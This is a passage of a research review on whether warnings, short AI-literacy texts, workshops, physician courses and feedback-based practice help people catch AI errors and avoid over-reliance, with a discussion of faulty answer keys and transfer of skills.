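In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which participants played clinicians looking for a made-up disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had the disease. Everyone had to get at least five of six practice pictures right before starting. Participants then classified 60 pictures, each shown with a label from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 pictures, and the ten it got wrong all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

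In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". A second group read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the second experiment, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

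| | With the AI's wrong advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

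In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read no message, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate is better than stating the accuracy. Their data are too weak to support this, because the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy did not differ significantly.

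The second experiment gives the best evidence that a warning can work. Warned participants followed the wrong advice less often than unwarned participants. On pictures with the opposite mix of colours, where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. This suggests that the warning helped people tell right advice from wrong and did not just make them more suspicious.

The same warning had almost no effect in the third experiment while the AI was on. Across the two experiments, warned participants misclassified about 24% of these pictures and unwarned participants about 32%. That difference may be a fair estimate of the warning's effect, but the two results are too far apart to give much confidence in it. Either way, most of the harm remained. People who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the same pictures, so nearly all of the warned participants' errors came from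 following the AI on a task they could do alone.

Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from picking up this habit. Their evidence from the third experiment is that unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage, so the second experiment is again the better evidence.

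Warning people about the AI's overall error rate may not be enough to stop them from following its mistakes. In the first experiment, students who had received no information estimated the rate at 22% on average, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet these students made the most errors, and they still followed the AI on pictures where it was wrong.

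### An instruction to stay sceptical

A trainer can also tell people what to do about the errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants classified images without advice, then classified the same images one to ten days later with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had worked out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Before the second session, half of the participants read instructions to use the AI's advice cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also read that some of its errors would be obvious and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

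Advice raised d' by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other group. This difference is tiny, and the ranges of plausible values overlap. The paper's discussion describes the result as no change with a slight tendency to get worse, which is more accurate than the abstract's description of worse performance. Only one of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction.

The small loss arose mainly because correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the other group. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. If the instruction had any effect, it made people use good advice a little less without protecting them much from bad advice.

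Both groups had read that the AI could make mistakes, so the experiment tested only the effect of extra emphasis on errors. The sceptical group received no method for checking an answer beyond their own intuition. Everyone read the instructions only once, before seeing 216 images. The researchers compare the instructions to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and note that an earlier study by Bo and colleagues found less over-reliance when a disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout.

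### Four minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. The text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of a text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips on using it. The 19 students who received it spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took 0.9 minutes.

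Each student then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students could accept the answer or choose from other options. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The table shows the results for the two groups.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
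| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who read the full text rejected significantly more right answers than the others did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong answers they accepted. Calculated from the averages, the full-text readers were more suspicious (criterion c of 0.15, compared with 0.51) and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' of about 0.37, compared with 0.73).

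At these rates, the trade-off would be poor in everyday use. With the assistant described earlier, which gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, readers of the full text would catch about 14 more errors than the others but reject about 142 more right answers.

The study is too small to establish that the text did harm. Each student saw only four right answers, and readers of the full text rejected an average of 1.5 of them, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, which may have left that group with more careful students than the other. The result is therefore more useful as a warning that such a text might do harm than as an estimate of its usual effect.

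Readers of the full text did report a larger gain than the other group in knowing how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so the lesson would have looked like a success on a feedback form.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

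### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop with 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common problems in AI answers. Then they practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, and tried it. They then evaluated the answer and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked a further question.

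Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the necessary information and three left some of it out, which usually led to a poor answer. The pupils did not know that some prompts were incomplete. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct before writing an answer themselves.

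| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for complete prompts. The workshop pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers also tracked the quality of the prompt more closely, which is the result most relevant to error detection. However, they were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d' of 0.53 against 0.28), so general suspicion may explain some of the change in which prompts they accepted.

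That suspicion seems to have done them little harm, because they knew what to do next. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they kept it. Workshop pupils who did the same showed no drop on average. Among pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt, asking more follow-up questions was associated with better answers only in the workshop group. Wrongly suspecting an error does less harm if the person responds with a good question instead of discarding the answer.

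The evidence has several weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. The comparison group received no lesson, so we can't separate the effect of practising from that of spending two hours thinking about chatbots. The pupils were mostly looking for incomplete answers, and the workshop did not teach them to verify facts in other sources.

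### Courses for doctors

Doctors know far more about medicine than these pupils did about science, so a lesson about AI can build on more knowledge. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

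Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently could not tell whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so the students might have done even worse without it.

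The longest course, for physicians in Pakistan, took 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed the course. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations available alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians were given recommendations without errors, while the other half were given a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

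The physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These figures cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the cases that contained them.

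The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or twice as many.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians trained to use language models completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only the usual resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They may have rejected some of its good advice, or their prompts may have produced worse answers.

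Again, every physician had received training, so the trial measured the benefit of the model, not the course. Together, the two trials suggest that trained physicians can follow a model too readily when it is wrong and still benefit less from it than they could when it is right. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to what they see on the screen.

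### Knowledge and overconfidence

Learning about AI could even make people too sure of the work they do with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, prompting ChatGPT at least once per problem. The participants got about 13 right, three more than people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study, but overestimated their score by about four.

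People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This was true of technical knowledge and also of critical appraisal, which one might expect to make people more careful. A second study with 452 people, which paid participants for judging their own performance accurately, had similar results.

This does not show that a course would make people overconfident. Participants rated their own AI literacy, and someone who overestimates their test score may also overestimate their knowledge of AI. They also did so after working on the problems, and those who thought they had done well may have felt more expert as a result.

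Other studies suggest the opposite. In one by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru cite, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely than those who were extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. In Yazan and colleagues' browsing study, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. All of these findings are correlations, so they can't establish what effect teaching would have.

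In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers on the logic study, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Most participants in the study sent ChatGPT only one prompt per problem, often just the copied question, and accepted the answer. People can do this even if they understand how a language model predicts text.

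### Why the results differ

The lessons differed in several ways at once, and no experiment varied only one of these. The table compares the five lessons that researchers tested with both good and bad AI output. For the workshop, the good and bad output were answers to complete and incomplete prompts.

| Lesson | Length | Included practice in checking answers | Learners could find the right answer alone |
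|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the tissue task | One or two sentences | No | Nearly always |
| Instruction to stay sceptical | A short text | No | Often |
| Text about ChatGPT | 4 minutes | No | Rarely |
| School workshop | 2 hours | Yes | Sometimes |
| Physicians' course | 20 hours | Taught critical evaluation | Sometimes |

Longer training does not always work better. A warning of one or two sentences reduced errors in one experiment, while planted errors still lowered the scores of physicians with 20 hours of training by 14 points. Morrill and Noetel's text worked, but the Estonian text, which was about as long, did not. Much of a long course may also cover prompts and technical background, which are useful but don't teach people to find mistakes.

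Learners' knowledge of the subject probably matters more. In the tissue task, participants who doubted the AI could resolve their doubts by looking at the picture again. The Estonian students usually had no way to do this. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times, compared with about 17 if they had guessed among four options. The text gave them a reason to distrust ChatGPT but no better way to solve the puzzle, so they had little basis for deciding which answers to reject.

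Practice may help people act usefully on their doubts. The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions, which pupils had practised asking. But the workshop was the only one of the five lessons with both such practice and an untrained comparison group. It was also much longer than the warnings and the text, so the effect may not be due to practice.

The conclusion also depends on whether a study measures how often people reject correct answers. If Puppart and Aru had shown only wrong answers, they would have seen a small, non-significant improvement and no sign of harm. The trial with planted errors included some correct advice, but its main scores combine all six cases, so they don't show how often physicians rejected that advice.

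Some of the disagreement may be chance. Vicente and Matute tested the same warning twice on nearly the same task. While the AI was on, the warning reduced errors by about 13 points in the first experiment and 3 in the second. When results vary that much within one laboratory, a single small study of a different lesson is weak evidence about which feature made that lesson succeed or fail.

A warning might do more if it told people where to expect errors. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell after people read a short text cautioning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In the tissue task, the AI failed on only one mix of colours, which none of the warnings mentioned.

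## Practice on AI answers with the correct answer shown

A warning rarely tells people where to expect errors. They might learn this for themselves by judging many AI answers and finding out each time whether they were right. Such training repeats four steps:

1. The trainee reads a question and the AI's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. The trainee commits to that judgment, preferably as a probability.
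3. The trainer shows the correct answer.
4. The trainer explains why the AI's answer was right or wrong.

Committing to a judgment stops people from convincing themselves afterwards that they had spotted the mistake. Showing the correct answer gives outcome feedback, and the explanation can add environmental feedback, which improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's art experiment. Each experiment below tested some of the four steps, but none tested all four on the ordinary mistakes of a current chatbot.

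### Assistants with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn from seeing the correct answer. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for.

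On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then came to agree with it.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Confidence before the last discussion | Last advice was wrong | Record: always right | Record: half right | Record: always wrong |
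|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | About half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | About half the time | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | Always | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | Always | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | About half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

People relied less on an assistant that had been wrong if they saw the correct answer after each discussion, but without that feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Chance could explain the gap in the third experiment between the 48% for the always-wrong assistant and the 38% for the always-right one. The third experiment is the best evidence for the effect of feedback because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, while the first two experiments took place at different times.

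People trusted the assistant from the start. In the fourth experiment, they went with the assistant's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before they had seen any evidence of its accuracy. Feedback mostly reduced this trust, but did not eliminate it. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about.

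The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who argued for assigned answers in the same way. Across all questions, they persuaded 65% of people, compared with 83% for the AI. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but did not significantly help the human advisers (51%, against 45% with a mixed record), possibly because they often explained even correct answers badly.

These figures probably overstate how easily people give in to an AI assistant at work. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, and the assistant's replies were meant to persuade them, unlike a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Three of the four experiments used only students, and each participant had only five short conversations.

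### Knowing the source and knowing the answer

The 67% in the third experiment is the share of people who gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from an assistant that had been right every time before. The assistant's last answer was always wrong, and the participant's own answer, held with 95% confidence on average, was right, so the figure doesn't measure well-placed trust. Without feedback, the share was 38%. People who had correctly learned from feedback that the assistant was good seem to have become easier to mislead when it made a mistake.

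A person can learn how reliable a source is without learning to tell which of its answers are wrong. Knowing its reliability is enough if the source is always right or always wrong. On two-option questions, a person could score 100% with an assistant that is always wrong by choosing the opposite of its recommendation. But if an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, someone who knows only its error rate can't tell which 100 are wrong.

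People can also resist an assistant's wrong answers without coming to trust it less. In the third experiment, people who did not see the correct answers went with the assistant's answer in 81% of disagreements on the first four questions when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the last question, those who had been given four wrong answers trusted the assistant as much as those who had been given four right ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

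On the last questions of the fourth experiment, people who saw the correct answers refused to switch on 37% of those where the AI was wrong and 22% of those where it was right, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If a refusal counts as flagging the answer, d', which measures how well they told wrong advice from right, is about 0.4. In the first experiment, where people were unsure of their own answers, those who saw the correct answers refused wrong advice slightly less often than right advice (18% against 24%).

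People's limited ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones seems to have come from what they already knew. Pooling the four experiments, the researchers estimate that someone 90% sure of their answer was about 17 percentage points less likely to give in to a wrong argument than to a right one. For someone 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point.

People had little chance to learn more than this in the experiments. The researchers decided where the assistant would be wrong, so its mistakes did not cluster in any subject or type of question, and participants saw the correct answer without an explanation. Five questions would also be very few for learning a pattern. The results show that feedback can change trust in a source within minutes, but they provide little evidence on whether longer practice on a real assistant's mistakes would teach people to recognise them.

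A study of radiologists suggests that trusting a source without being able to judge its answers can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a simulated AI's ratings of 50 mammograms. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Every group saw the ten correct ratings first, so the study can't show how much those ratings contributed to the drop in accuracy.

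### Experiencing failures and hearing about them

Research on automation tests practice more clearly, because it compared people who experienced failures in training with people who were only told that failures could happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves.

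Both groups were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two for the other. After each of three 20-minute sessions, the experimenter gave the second group feedback on how well they had detected faults. The table shows what the 23 students in the analysis did in a 100-minute test.

| | Only heard about failures | Experienced missed faults |
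|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The large difference at the first missed fault had almost vanished by the second. The other students had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the trained students had from practice. Such training is therefore useful because it lets people experience their first failure where it does no harm, which matters most when one failure at work could be disastrous.

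The training did not protect students against a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had earlier checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who didn't. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

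An earlier study by the same laboratory found the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. The errors reduced their trust only in the function that had failed. A person who has practised only on false statements from a chatbot may also miss an important clause that it leaves out of a contract summary.

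A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits the wrong diagnosis well but is too strong for the missed faults, where experience clearly helped. Both results come from very small groups, tested on the same day they were trained.

### Debugging an AI

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested something closer to the full training loop. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They decided alone, saw an AI's verdict with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and decided again. The AI was right about eight of the ten reviews in each set.

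Between the two sets, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They said whether its verdict was correct and adjusted any highlights that seemed wrong. After each review, they saw whether the verdict had been correct and which adjustments they had missed. The researchers designed half of these practice verdicts to be wrong. The fourth group worked on the same eight reviews without feedback.

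The exercise did not help people use the AI better. The table shows averages for the three groups that did it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's verdict after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right and they were wrong | 62% | 70% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong and they were right | 64% | 61% |

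Ideally, people would keep their own answer more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. They barely did so before the exercise, and afterwards they kept it more often when the AI was right. The last row is a rough estimate because each set had only two wrong verdicts, but nothing in the table suggests that people got better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

He and colleagues think that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses may have put people off. The exercise may also have had no effect, because they found no significant differences in how much the four groups changed, including the one without feedback. Some of the decline may have been fatigue, as the sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

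Several features of the exercise made success unlikely. People underestimated the AI from the start, guessing that it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews, and then practised on verdicts that were wrong half the time. Much of the feedback concerned single words, such as whether "Hotel" should count as a sign of a fake. The researchers had set the correct highlights by hand, and people could learn to match them without learning when the AI's verdict was wrong. The order of the eight practice reviews made no significant difference, whether a group saw the AI's better work first, its worse work first or a random mix.

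### How much a few errors change

A practice set with many errors could teach people that the AI is worse than it is. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people react to different error rates. For each of ten diagrams, 577 American participants predicted the result of an AI tool's attempt and then saw what it had produced. They earned ten cents for each correct prediction. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

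Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

The bids moved in the right direction, but not by much. If people had expected the tool to work for them as often as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, a range of 20 cents rather than the 6 observed. People had to write their own instructions to the tool, which may explain some of the caution among those who saw only one failure.

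This experiment measured willingness to use a tool, which depends on knowing the source. The researchers compared average bids but did not test whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong. That test would be more relevant to error detection, because the failures followed a simple pattern that participants could have learned. Anthis and colleagues propose follow-up experiments with patterns that are harder to notice.

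### When explanations teach

To learn which answers are wrong, people probably need to know why, but they learn little from an explanation they don't need to think about. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. When an AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people learned no more than when they were told only whether their own answer was right, even if they made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice.

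People did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left them to make the decision themselves. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that this made people engage more deeply with the explanation. People also learned when they saw a correct explanation after giving their own answer, as in the last step of the training loop.

The content of an explanation may matter too. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2025), explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved the decisions people later made without AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites this result alongside the nutrition experiments. In training on AI errors, such an explanation would show why the wrong answer looks right and identify the step where its reasoning fails.

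Trattner's own theory is that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves before they see the explanation. Suppose an assistant says there is too little evidence that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, because the only trial was in trained athletes. Trainees asked for a verdict can copy the assistant's without reading anything, but to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to notice that it studied the wrong people.

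According to the theory, an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that sometimes errs, because people stop checking its answers. Asking them a question they can't answer by copying the assistant should remove that disadvantage. Trattner has tested these ideas only in simulations, but such questions may be a practical way to make trainees work on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

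### When the answer key is wrong

Every step after the trainee's judgment depends on someone knowing the correct answer, and strong AI systems have made this harder. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from experts in each area. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. The researchers first thought it had failed on several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found that the AI had been right each time and their own solutions contained subtle errors.

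Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists re-examined questions from six widely used tests, mostly ones on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In the three tests drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent AI errors to faulty questions, solutions or grading, and the other four were the model's mistakes. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official solution gave the same value in a different form, √6P/18.

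Mistakes in the answer key mislead trainees more as the AI improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, all of which the AI answers correctly. If the AI is wrong on 200 others, the key marks 220 of its answers as errors, and 9% of those are right. If the AI is wrong on only 20 others, the key marks 40 answers as errors, and half of those are right. Half of the marked errors would then teach trainees to reject correct answers, so their judgment would get worse even though their measured hit rate might rise.

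Trainers can limit this damage by asking a second expert to review every disagreement between the AI and the answer key, without telling the expert which answer is which. There will be few disagreements if the AI is good. The expert should also check a sample of the answers on which the two agree, because both can be wrong in the same way. Trainees who dispute the key should be able to get it reviewed, since the best trainees will sometimes be right.

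An answer key also has to specify whether it covers only the conclusion or the supporting details too. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes supported a correct answer with a false detail. For example, it said Mount Everest would be 0.15 millimetres high on an Earth the size of a billiard ball, when the figure should be about 0.04. A trainee who flags that answer has found a real error, but the flag would be scored as a false alarm if the key covers only the conclusion.

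### Choosing the practice answers

The designer first has to decide how many practice answers will be wrong. If very few are, trainees have little to learn from and may stop looking for errors. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If too many answers are wrong, trainees may learn to expect errors everywhere.

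Trattner's theory includes a formula that shows how this could happen:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct answers seen) / (k + answers seen)

Here k is the weight the trainee gives to a statement about reliability, measured in number of answers. Suppose a trainer says that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and the trainee gives this as much weight as ten answers (k = 10). After eight practice answers, half of them wrong, the trainee's estimate falls to (8 + 4) / 18, or 67%, which is less accurate than the trainer's figure.

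One solution would be to split the training into two rounds. The first could contain many errors, so that trainees learn what they look like, and the trainer would tell them that errors are more frequent than normal. The second would use the assistant's real error rate, so that trainees can adjust how much doubt they need before flagging an answer. None of the experiments above compared this with a single round.

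Trainees must commit to a judgment before they see the correct answer, but how soon afterwards they should see it is less clear. Jones and colleagues gave feedback after each conversation, while Bahner and colleagues waited until the end of each 20-minute session, and both changed how people behaved. Neither study compared different delays. If feedback has to wait, for example because an expert needs to check the answer, trainees should write down the reason for their judgment so that they can later see what misled them.

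The errors also need to resemble those that people will meet at work. Planting errors in correct answers takes little work, and the trainer knows exactly what is wrong, but planted errors can be too easy to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 55% of planted errors that moved a rating by four points but only 29% of those that moved it by two. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They also rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so practice should require trainees to correct the answer as well as flag it.

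Asking an AI to argue for a wrong answer can leave other clues that the answer is wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI assistants openly gave up their position in 8% of conversations when arguing for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when arguing for a true one. They also used less mathematics when the answer was false. Trainees could learn to spot these signs and still miss errors that an AI makes when it hasn't been asked to argue for a wrong answer.

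Real errors can look quite different, because the source may be genuine and relevant but not fit the problem. On one of the physics problems, which had four dimensions, two models used five-dimensional formulas from a relevant paper. On another, Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a published paper instead of from the question. A reader who checked only that the source exists would miss these errors.

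If an assistant is wrong on 2% of questions, someone has to check 2,000 answers to find about 40 real errors. A trainer who can't check that many could collect a few real errors, work out how each one arose, and plant new ones of the same kind. Mixing in some real errors would show whether trainees were learning to catch the AI's own mistakes or only the planted ones.

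## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks and new models

People who practise on a set of AI answers learn to spot the mistakes in that set. At work they meet other mistakes, often in other subjects, and may soon be using a different model. A course is much more useful if the skill it teaches still works after these changes.

### What transfer requires

Suppose a course teaches people to check an assistant's answers about history by opening the cited book at the cited page. Weeks later, a trainee asks the assistant about a drug, and it cites a clinical trial. To catch an error, the trainee has to notice that the history lesson applies, recall it and adapt it to a trial report. The trainee also needs enough medical knowledge to see whether the trial supports the claim.

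Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish between retrieving an earlier problem from memory and working out how its parts correspond to those of the new one. Researchers often test retrieval by telling some people that something they saw earlier may help. If this hint improves their results, they had the knowledge but had not thought to use it. Novick and Holyoak report that most studies find this.

How much can go wrong also depends on what has changed since the training. The table continues the history example.

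| What is new | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Other history answers from the same assistant | The trainee memorised the practice answers |
| Subject | A medical answer that cites a trial | The trainee doesn't see the connection or can't judge the trial |
| Kind of error | A history answer that leaves out a decisive event | The trainee checks only the references |
| Model | A new assistant that cites real pages, but ones that don't support its claims | The trainee stops checking once the page turns out to exist |

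Most of the experiments described so far tested people on new items. The few results on new kinds of error are mixed. People who played the Terry Hughes game improved as much on forms of confirmation bias it did not teach as on those it did. But engineering students who had practised on faults that an automated aid missed were no better than others at rejecting the aid's wrong diagnosis.

### Failing to see that a known solution applies

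Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran the best-known experiments on this problem, published in 1980 and 1983. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads to arrive together.

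According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without the story and about 30% after reading it. Roughly another 50% found it once the researchers told them to use the story. So the story could help about 70 people in 100 who would not have solved the problem alone, but only about 20 of them used it without being told. Some of the other 50 may have needed only a second attempt, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

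Explaining the principle does little to help. Needham and Begg (1991) report that people rarely applied it to the tumour problem on their own, even when the experimenter had stated it. Reading two stories with the same solution worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also tried three stories, which helped only if people made specific comparisons between them.

Even this benefit can disappear when the setting changes. Needham and Begg describe a study by Spencer and Weisberg in which people who had read two stories did not apply the stories' solution to the tumour problem when a different experimenter presented it in a different ink and typeface. An employee who practises in a training app and then works in a chat window faces a bigger change.

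A course on AI errors should therefore use examples from several subjects and ask trainees what the examples have in common. For instance, trainees could compare a false page reference, a real trial that studied the wrong patients, and a correct formula for the wrong number of dimensions. In all three, the source looks relevant, and people can find the error only by comparing the source with the question. Nobody appears to have tested whether such comparisons help people catch AI errors.

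### From one subject to another

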